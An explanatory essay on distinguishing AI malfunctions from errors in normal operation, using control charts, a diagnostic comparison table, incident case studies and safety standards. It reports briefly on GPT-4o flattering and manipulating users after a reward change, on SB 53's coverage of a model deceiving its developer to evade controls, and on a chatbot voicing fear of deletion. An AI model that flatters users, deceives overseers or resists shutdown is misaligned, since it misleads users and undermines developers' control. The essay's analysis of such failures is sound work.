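When a chatbot invents the title of a dissertation, a developer cannot tell from the title whether the chatbot is broken. To estimate how likely it is to be broken, the developer needs to know how often working copies and broken copies each make this kind of error, and how common broken copies are.

### How much one error proves

Suppose a skin classifier runs in 10,000 clinics and 1% of these deployments are faulty. A faulty deployment gets half of its cases wrong, and a sound one gets 5% wrong. If every clinic submits one case, the 100 faulty deployments make about 50 errors and the 9,900 sound ones make about 495. A clinic that sees an error therefore has about a 9% chance (50 in 545) of having a faulty deployment.

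A faulty deployment is ten times as likely to err as a working one, so each error multiplies the odds of a fault by 10. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 10 to 99 (a 9% chance of a fault) after one error, 100 to 99 (50%) after two and 1,000 to 99 (91%) after three.

The 91% figure applies to three errors in a row. Correct answers are evidence against a fault, because a sound deployment gives them 95% of the time and a faulty one only 50%. If a clinic sees three errors in ten cases, the chance of a fault is only about 10%. People rarely write in about correct answers, so a developer who reads only complaints can easily mistake three errors in ten for three in a row.

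The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, so that one error by a deployment does not make the next more likely. If a nurse submits the same photograph three times, a classifier that repeats the same calculation will make the same error three times, and the chance of a fault stays at 9%. Three different photographs of one odd-looking lesion fall between these cases. If a sound classifier that has misjudged one of them has a 40% chance of misjudging the next, while a faulty one still errs half the time, each extra error multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.25, and three errors bring the chance of a fault to about 14%. A thousand user complaints about the same invented title may likewise all result from one gap in the training text.

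The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%. After a risky software update, a developer might reasonably think that 20% of deployments are faulty. A single error would then raise the chance of a fault to 71%.

### Common causes and special causes

Factories faced this problem before software developers did. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone system, distinguished two sources of variation in a manufacturing process. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to popularise the idea, called them common causes and special causes. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in raw material. A special cause is something unusual, such as a worn tool.

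Shewhart's control chart helps people decide when to look for a special cause. It plots a result over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose that a classifier handles 400 cases a day and that a sound copy gets 5% of them wrong. Then

expected errors = 400 × 0.05 = 20

standard deviation = √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

upper limit = 20 + 3 × 4.4 ≈ 33.

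A sound copy will have a day with 29 or more errors about once a month, so one such day doesn't suggest a malfunction. A day with 40 errors is worth investigating, because chance alone would produce a day at least that bad less than once in 50 years. The lower limit is about 7, so a day with 3 errors is also worth investigating, since the person who records the errors may be away.

The upper limit is a compromise. A copy with no fault will cross it about once every 16 months. With a lower limit, engineers would find real faults sooner but would also search more often for faults that don't exist.

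A special cause is not always a malfunction. Forty errors could come from a corrupted file, but they could also come from a new camera or from a specialist who sent the clinic all of the week's hardest cases. Common-cause variation can also reflect a problem, such as a badly chosen training set, which affects the system's results every day.

#### Why correcting for chance makes things worse

Deming used a funnel to show what happens when people treat common-cause variation as if it had a special cause. Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target, and after each drop moves the funnel to compensate for the last miss. The marbles end up more scattered than if the funnel had stayed where it was.

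Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the random deviations of the first two drops, each with variance σ². If the funnel stays over the target, the second marble misses by ε₂. If someone moves the funnel by −ε₁ after the first drop, the second marble misses by ε₂ − ε₁, which has variance 2σ².

Suppose the classifier's 20 daily errors are all false alarms, and an engineer sees 29 on Monday. The engineer raises the cut-off until the expected number is 11, and makes a corresponding adjustment after each later day. The standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 4.4 to about 6.2, and the classifier also misses more cancers on days when the cut-off is high. There may be good reasons to move the cut-off, but they have to be based on the consequences of misses and false alarms over many days rather than on Monday's count.

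#### Charts for deployed models

Hospitals already use control charts to track things like infection rates. In 2022 Jean Feng and colleagues proposed that hospitals set up special units to look after their clinical algorithms, and that these units adapt control charts to monitor the algorithms.

The main obstacle is counting the errors, because a clinic may learn about a missed melanoma months later or never. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, imagines a start-up that sells automatic transcripts and has no idea how well its model is doing unless a customer complains. A team can instead chart something that is available at once, such as the share of lesions that the classifier calls malignant or the average amount of red in the images. Swapped colour channels would probably change the average amount of red within a day, before anyone knew the diagnoses. But the share of lesions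 called malignant can also change because the patients have changed.

A chart won't reveal an error that a system has made consistently from the start. The classifier trained on referrals misses the same kinds of melanoma in its hundredth week as in its first. If the clinic calculates the baseline from the first few months, the baseline already includes those misses, and every later day looks normal. Statisticians would call such a process "in control", which means only that it is predictable, and improving it requires a change to the design.

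### Five comparisons

A signal on a chart is a reason to look for a cause by comparing the system with something else. The table lists five comparisons to make in order. The order is sensible because the earlier comparisons mostly take less work, and questioning the training objective is a waste of time if the file is corrupt.

| Compare the system with | Result | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
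| A reference copy with the same parameters | The copy gives different outputs | Malfunction in this deployment | Repair or replace it |
| An earlier version | The earlier version does better | The update contained a bug or a bad choice | Undo it and find the change responsible |
| Its own record on familiar inputs | It does badly only on unfamiliar ones | Sound system outside its normal conditions | Restrict its use |
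| Its own record on familiar inputs | It errs at the usual rate | Error in normal operation | Move the threshold, or let the model abstain |
| The training objective | The wrong output scores badly | Training fell short | Get more data, change the model or train again |
| The intended function | The output scores well but is not what people need | Design error in the objective | Retrain on a different objective |

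A reference copy is useful only if the engineer gives it the right input. If a software update has swapped the colour channels, the reference copy must receive the original photograph and prepare it with its own code. If the engineer gives it numbers the faulty software has already reordered, both copies will give the same wrong answer. With a language model, the engineer must also turn off the random choice of words or compare many answers from each copy.

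A new version usually differs from the earlier one in more than one way. If the developers have retrained the model, some changes will be due to luck, because training runs can differ in ways that tests on held-out data miss, as Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) explains. So if the new version gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right, and about 12 right that the old one got wrong, there is no cause for concern. If it gets 30 newly wrong and only 5 newly right, the update has probably made things worse.

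Comparison with familiar inputs distinguishes errors caused by the unfamiliar camera from those caused by the sensibly chosen threshold. Kästner reports that many experts think it unfair to judge a model on inputs unlike its training data, much as it would be unfair to test a primary-school child on secondary-school mathematics. That excuses the model, but whoever connected the camera is still responsible for the mismatch. The comparison is harder to make for large language models because, as Kästner notes, they learn from so much text that it is difficult to say what would be unfamiliar to them.

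A model can do misleadingly well on its training objective when the training data contain a shortcut, like the snow behind the wolves. In one of Kästner's examples, medical scans usually have the scanner's ID number embedded in them. If one scanner was used mostly for the sickest patients, a model could learn to read the number instead of the scan, and testing it on images from the same scanners would not reveal this. To find the problem, developers would have to compare what the model does with what the hospital wanted it to do.

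The intended function may be something nobody can measure. A well-known model from the 1990s, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, learned from Pittsburgh hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying. This was true, because the hospitals treated such patients aggressively. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient aggressively wants to know what would happen without that treatment. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that decision makers usually want predictions like this, about circumstances that did not occur. Retraining on a different objective is then difficult, because hospitals have few records of asthmatics who did not receive special care. Until someone finds a way to estimate the risk without aggressive treatment, it is safer to restrict the model's use.

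*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes a much finer scheme of diagnosis, which treats the anomalies of AI systems as diseases and lists 45 disorders with diagnostic criteria and treatments for each. It splits hallucination into several disorders, which makes sense if a shortage of data and a poor method of choosing words call for different treatments. But it defines a disease as any classifiable anomaly, so a diagnosis does not establish whether anything is broken. It mentions retraining, better data and guardrails as treatments, none of which would repair a corrupted file. The paper acknowledges that experts have not yet agreed on the categories and that it has not worked out which alternative diagnoses a developer should rule out.

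### Breakdowns and bugs

Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict what things will do helps explain why the comparison with a reference copy comes first. When we take what Dennett calls the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett observed that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, because it is far too laborious for everyday use. For example, we can use a chess computer's program to explain its moves, but not why it makes no move when someone has unplugged it.

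As a rough test, a wrong output is not a malfunction if the way developers built and trained the system is enough to explain it. The referral classifier's labels, for example, are enough to explain its errors. Explaining the errors of a copy with corrupted parameters requires a further cause, such as a failing disk.

Software complicates the test because it often has several layers of design. A mistake in another program explains the swapped colour channels, so an engineer has to look beyond the classifier's training but doesn't need to appeal to physics. An error is a breakdown of the classifier when its explanation lies outside the classifier's own design, whether in a chip or in the surrounding code.

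Even a bizarre error may be explained by the system's design. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) imagines a script that prepares training examples for a code-writing model and replaces every `cout`, the usual output command in C++, with `print`, which belongs to Python. The model then consistently writes faulty C++. Chacón Sartori says that such errors are not anomalies, because they follow from the training data. That is right about the model, but the script has a bug that the developers have to fix before they train again.

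Christian Kästner argued in a 2020 essay that a wrong prediction is not a bug, because a bug is a departure from a specification, and developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the task. He compared a trained model to a specification that a program has derived from data, and concluded that the right question is whether the model suits the job. In a later book, Kästner contrasts a function that calculates tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. A tester can check the first against the tax code, but the second's description, "return the text spoken", gives only its purpose and doesn't define when a transcript is good enough.

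The argument is sound for single predictions, and it is a useful warning against filing a bug report for every misclassified photograph. But a wrong prediction can be evidence of a bug in the code that loads the image and runs the model, because that code does have a specification. Developers of language models have also begun to write general rules of conduct. A chatbot reply that breaks one of these rules departs from a specification, although the rules don't determine the right reply to every message.

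### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked at first like normal variation. In September Anthropic published "A postmortem of three recent issues", which attributed the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models:

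- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler interfered with the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

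Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how slowly the causes became clear. According to the log, the first Sonnet 4 problem lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. By 12 September it had found the causes of all the reported problems, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

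A control chart might not have helped much at the beginning. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a misrouted request goes wrong half the time and any other request 5% of the time, and that somebody checks 400 answers a day. If 1% of requests are misrouted, the expected number of errors rises from 20 to about 22, which nobody would notice. At 16% it rises to about 49, well above the chart's limit of 33. To detect the 1% fault reliably, Anthropic would have had to check more than 21,000 answers a day. A fault that affects few requests is hard to separate from ordinary variation, and Anthropic had three, with different symptoms on different platforms.

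The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says that internal checks did not catch the faults right away and that the team found them through numerous user reports. Some users had correctly noticed a change but speculated that Anthropic was quietly limiting quality to save computing power, which the company denied.

The first of the five comparisons applied here because the bugs were outside the models' parameters. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and requires them to give equivalent results, so each platform can serve as a reference for the others. The affected deployments did worse than other deployments of the same model, even though their hardware was working. Floridi and colleagues would presumably, and correctly, trace this to design errors in the router, the server settings and the compiler. It was still a malfunction for someone who wanted an answer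 from Claude, and the remedy was to repair the deployment without changing the model.

InfoQ also quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against known answers. Anthropic planned to rely more on evaluations of overall quality. Hearn's criticism fits Kästner's distinction. Nobody can list the right answers to everything a user might ask Claude, but it is easy to check whether a program has found the most probable tokens in a list.

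### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's problem in April 2025 looked similar from outside, since ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week, suddenly got worse. The company began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that evening it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

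No part of the system had broken. OpenAI's post-training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 4, while users' ratings give the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal is weighted at 90% and the ratings at 10%, the candid reply scores higher, by 6.8 to 4.5. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.5 to 6. Training now favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed and each may be reasonable on its own.

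Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user trial and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured approval, which the new signal rewarded. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

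A reference copy of OpenAI's updated model with the same parameters would have flattered people just as much. Undoing the update worked because the previous version did better, but it would also have worked for a bug, so its success doesn't show that OpenAI repaired a fault. The users' questions were ordinary, and the training program did what its signals rewarded. The flattery was wrong by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how models should behave, which explicitly discourage it. The episode was therefore a design error, and restoring the old version only gave OpenAI time to change the rewards and add tests for sycophancy.

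### Two cases from 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, which were not all of the same kind.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the tool appear to freeze. In its tests, medium reasoning had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. This resembles a badly placed threshold, since everything worked as intended but the trade-off was wrong.

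The change of 26 March contained a real bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so the model repeatedly lost track of why it had done things. The bug got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. When engineers later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

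On 16 April, after several weeks of tests had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API, through which other companies' programs use the same models, was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the tool rather than the models. An engineer who stopped looking after finding the bug would have left the other two problems in place.

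The other case involves only training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. By those figures, goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

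To find the cause, researchers compared replies to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had also spread to conversations without that personality. OpenAI thinks it spread partly because training reused models' own replies as examples, which reinforced any tics in them.

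OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary model bugs, which tend to show up as a sudden fall in a test score and lead back to a specific change. A chart of how often the model mentioned goblins would have shown the first jump clearly, but no one would think to make one until the mentions had become a nuisance. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins.

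## Classifying and reporting incidents

Engineers debugging their own system can compare copies of it and read its logs. Regulators and the people who keep incident databases usually can't, but they still have to decide which errors belong together and which require a report. The car industry makes the clearest existing use of the distinction between malfunction and error in normal operation, with a separate safety standard for each.

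### Two standards for one missed pedestrian

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's safety-related electronics. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

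Suppose a car on a dark road fails to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle across it. ISO 26262 covers this as a random hardware failure if a cracked joint froze the camera's picture, and as a systematic failure if a programming mistake discarded some of the pictures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls this standard "fault-oriented". Engineers anticipate such failures and rate each danger by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily someone could keep control. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are.

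Now suppose that the camera, chips and code have no faults, but the training images included few people pushing bicycles at night, and the program classifies the woman as a parked vehicle. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because it assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with deviations from it (ISO, 2022). Under ISO 21448, the program has a *functional insufficiency*. This may be a limit on what the technology can do, such as poor recognition of bicycles in the dark, or a gap in the specification, for example if the developers never specified how the car should respond to people who cross the road outside a marked crossing. An insufficiency has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it, in this case the combination of darkness and a bicycle. The car then fails to slow down, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, including whether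 a human driver brakes in time.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The system reported no faults, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

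The division between the two standards doesn't exactly match the one between malfunction and error in normal operation. A programming mistake affects every copy of the software, so it is a design error, yet ISO 26262 treats its effects as malfunctioning behaviour. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but says they need different measures. Engineers can find many programming mistakes by checking the code against its specification. To find insufficiencies, they have to search for situations that nobody thought of, and the remedy may be to change the function, restrict where the car uses it or give control back to the driver. If the skin classifier were part of a car, its swapped colour channels would fall under ISO 26262, and the unfamiliar camera, the threshold and the referral target under ISO 21448.

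#### How many misses are tolerable

Because a sound car will sometimes miss a pedestrian, developers who follow ISO 21448 have to set an acceptance criterion, which they might derive from traffic statistics. Suppose they decide to tolerate one dangerous miss per million hours. If misses occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developers need a test so long that a car with the rate λ would get through it without a miss only 5% of the time:

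e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ.

To meet a limit of one miss per million hours, the test requires three million hours of driving without a miss. Passing would show that dangerous misses of every kind are rare enough, whether they come from cracked joints or from too few pictures of bicycles in the training data.

#### What the AI specification adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI, extending parts of ISO 26262 to cover an AI system's malfunctions and parts of ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. It also adds a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its source and guidance on managing datasets, where engineers would look for the missing bicycles. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers functions that don't depend on situational awareness, such as those of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

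*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a translation of the tolerable risk for the whole car into a tolerable error rate for the AI component, which nobody has yet done for cars that drive themselves but expect a person to take over on request. The translation is hard because the risk also depends on whether other components fail at the same time. Suppose the camera program misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a backup sensor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the backup misses every pedestrian the camera misses, both miss one in 1,000, which is a hundred times as many with the same camera program.

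ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. In October 2026 it registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), whose scope mentions only "AI errors". The project is to define the vocabulary for a series of standards. If it does not distinguish between kinds of AI error, engineers will find it harder to tell which measures apply.

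### What officials mean by "malfunction"

ISO's standards guide the people who build cars. Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, and their authors use "malfunction" in several senses.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA rule 21 CFR 803.3 defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the device's label. If a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the maker must report it whether or not the device malfunctioned. The rule expressly includes injuries that result from poor design or user error. If nobody was hurt, the maker must report the event only if the device malfunctioned and the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened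 again.

The definition therefore matters most for near misses. Suppose a sound skin classifier calls a melanoma benign, and a dermatologist notices the same afternoon. If the label gives a 92% detection rate for melanomas, "perform as intended" can be read two ways. The maker can argue that there is nothing to report, because one miss is compatible with that rate. A critic can reply that the program is intended to find melanomas and did not find this one.

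The EU AI Act largely avoids this problem. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, an error in normal operation counts if it leads to such harm. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 supports this reading, since its examples include misclassifications and a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a harmful decision.

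The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. The EU has since moved to postpone its rules for those systems, to December 2027 for most and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them the duty to report has little to apply to.

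In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The word "use" makes the definition of an incident broad enough to include harm from errors made by a system that is working normally. The definition itself does not require anyone to report incidents or hazards.

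California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law does not rely on the word "malfunction", and an undamaged model can cause all of these incidents, so the law covers some errors in normal operation. It presumably does not cover a chatbot that causes one patient's death by inventing a drug dose.

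The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the word "malfunction" most broadly. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. This works for a survey that mainly needs to separate accidents from misuse, but it would mislead an engineer who took it to mean that a model that invents facts has a broken part.

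The table applies the five texts to a sound classifier that misses a melanoma.

| Text | The patient comes to serious harm | A doctor catches the error in time |
|---|---|---|
| US medical-device rule | The maker must report it | The maker must report it only if it counts as a malfunction likely to cause serious harm next time |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, although makers of medical devices report most harm under separate EU law | Not a serious incident |
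| OECD definition | An incident, with no duty to report | A hazard, with no duty to report |
| SB 53 | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A malfunction, with no duty to report | A malfunction, with no duty to report |

### Recalls without a broken part

American car-safety law defines a defect to include defects in "performance" as well as in construction, components and materials, so it too does not require a broken part.

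In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained that the software had mispredicted the pickup's path because the pickup was not facing the way it was moving. Two working copies of the software had made the same mistake about the same pickup, which is strong evidence of a design error. Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars. In December 2025, it recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. In both recalls, the remedy was a new version of the software.

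Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day, and that one of them had no fix yet. A recall therefore requires neither a broken part nor a known repair. It depends on whether the car's behaviour poses an unreasonable risk, so the maker cannot avoid one by showing that the car drove exactly as its software dictated. The disadvantage is that the public cannot tell from the word "recall" whether the cars have loose wires or software that misinterprets tow trucks.

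### What the records contain

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation program had rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them". A press report blamed "a software malfunction".

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor use this case to illustrate a scheme for labelling the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what technical cause made it fail. They link each label to a passage in the reports and mark it as "known" or "potential". Reports of the arrest mentioned that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. The labels for the failure were "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". The journalist had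 called the error a malfunction, but these labels describe an error that a sound system could be expected to make.

This may well be right, but nobody outside Facebook could rule out a bug. When Pittaras and McGregor described the scheme, expert annotators had covered about 12% of the database, and only about half of their labels were "known". Annotating an incident took them 20 to 30 minutes if they also had to create new labels. Most incidents received more than one label per category, partly because causes combine. For example, a biased model may stay biased because its developers cannot see how it works.

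*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023, and found the reporting system insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The reports were concentrated on very few products, and the system is better suited to discrete breakdowns than to a model whose patients have gradually become unlike those in its training data. For example, a doctor who sees the skin classifier miss one melanoma in a photograph from the unfamiliar camera has no way of knowing how many others it has missed in photographs from that camera.

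#### Six modes and 28 factors

Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, derived a typology from 466 incidents reported between 2013 and 2023. They used a computer-assisted version of grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories from the data instead of choosing them in advance. The typology has six modes of failure: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment.

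Malfunction is only one of the six categories, which fits the view that much harm from AI comes from systems that are working normally. But the categories seem to describe different things. "Misuse" refers to what people did, "bias" to a pattern in the results, and "malfunction" to the state of the system. A copy of a model with corrupted parameters that makes errors mainly on dark skin would seem to belong under both bias and malfunction. A count of incidents in each category would therefore be a poor estimate of how often AI systems break.

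Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, classify AI failures by cause alone. They list 28 factors, grouped by whether the problem lies in a system's input, processing or output, and by whether somebody failed to do something (omission) or did something wrong (commission). They roughly equate omissions with design flaws and commissions with implementation flaws, but warn that the categories are not strict.

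One of Chanda and Banerjee's examples is a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas. The bus stopped when it detected a lorry reversing towards its path, but it didn't stop far enough away or sound its horn, and the lorry scraped it. They classify this as an omission in the input because the developers had not provided for such a situation. Investigators also found that the operator kept the manual controls locked in a storage compartment, so the attendant on board could neither move the bus nor use the horn. The lorry driver, whom the police fined on the spot, had seen the bus coming and assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance. How well a cause-based scheme works therefore depends on which cause the analyst chooses to record.

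### Systems that never worked

A system may also fail because its task is impossible. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that scholars and policymakers too often assume that AI products work and then debate whether their use is ethical. From a repository of more than 800 cases, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, such as exaggerated claims. The cases show how varied such failures are, but they cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

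Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a working product and find each incomplete. The first is fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is living up to the vendor's claims, but a product can do that and still not solve the customer's problem. The third is "meeting stakeholder expectations", which would count almost every ethical complaint as a failure. These definitions correspond roughly to the standards of intention, specification and user's purpose. The researchers list ways a product can fail instead of choosing one definition.

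Their example of an impossible task is inferring from people's faces whether they are criminals. Nobody could fix a program built to do this. Under Baker's definition, the program cannot malfunction, because it could never have done its intended job. But "error in normal operation" is also misleading, since the phrase suggests a system that normally succeeds. The mistake was building the program, and the remedy is to withdraw it.

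Other tasks are impossible for practical reasons. Raji and colleagues say this is true of many tools that predict where crime will occur, because accurate records of where crimes happen do not exist. Police find more crime where they look for it, so a bigger model would only learn more precisely where they look. The skin classifier had a similar problem, because its labels depended on which patients doctors referred.

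Sometimes nobody knows whether a system works. In 2015 ETS, an American testing organisation, used voice recognition to find foreign students in Britain who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The British government began cancelling visas before it had obtained any expert opinion on the method, so it had no baseline for calling an error expected. Experts for the two sides later estimated error rates between 1% and 30%. A false accusation would be a rare miss at the lowest estimate, but at the highest the method would be useless as evidence against any one student.

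### Diagnosing machines like patients

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) proposes classifying AI failures the way psychiatry classifies mental disorders. It lists 32 dysfunctions, including "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for a system that gets stuck in repetitive reasoning, and gives each one diagnostic criteria, presumed causes and possible treatments. The paper uses the psychiatric language as an analogy and does not claim that machines suffer. A vocabulary for symptoms could help people who have to describe a system's behaviour before anyone knows the cause.

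To test the scheme, 12 volunteers read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the most popular diagnosis 83.8% of the time. Even random choices would have matched it about 48% of the time, because the most popular diagnosis is whichever one the volunteers chose most often. The volunteers also could not answer "none of these", and the explanation beside a diagnosis sometimes repeated the description. For example, one option for a Google chatbot that had expressed fear of deletion was "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted".

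More seriously, the categories may group together things that have gone wrong in different ways. The paper defines a dysfunction as something beyond "isolated errors or simple bugs". Yet its test cases include a caching bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and faulty trading code that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both were software faults with ordinary remedies. Wakefield's account of mental disorder at least requires that some internal mechanism has failed, whereas several of the 32 dysfunctions, such as flattering users at the expense of accuracy, can result from training that produced exactly the behaviour it rewarded.

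The mistranslated greeting is also among the test cases. One of the options was "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection", described on the form as seeing false patterns and as "AI conspiracy theories". Pittaras and McGregor's label, limited training data, at least points to a possible remedy, which is to collect more Arabic text. Psychiatrists classify mostly by symptoms because they do not know the causes of most mental disorders. AI developers can often find a cause by comparing copies, versions and training data, so they have less reason to classify by symptoms alone.

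### Harm or cause

A harm-based scheme sorts incidents by what happened to people, and a cause-based scheme sorts them by what went wrong in the system. In the Facebook case, it was clear within days that the police had arrested an innocent man, but researchers who labelled the incident years later still had to guess at part of the cause.

The main advantage of reporting by harm is that nobody has to settle what a trained model's function is before reporting an incident. US regulators use this approach for driverless cars. Companies must report crashes above a certain severity if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who or what was to blame.

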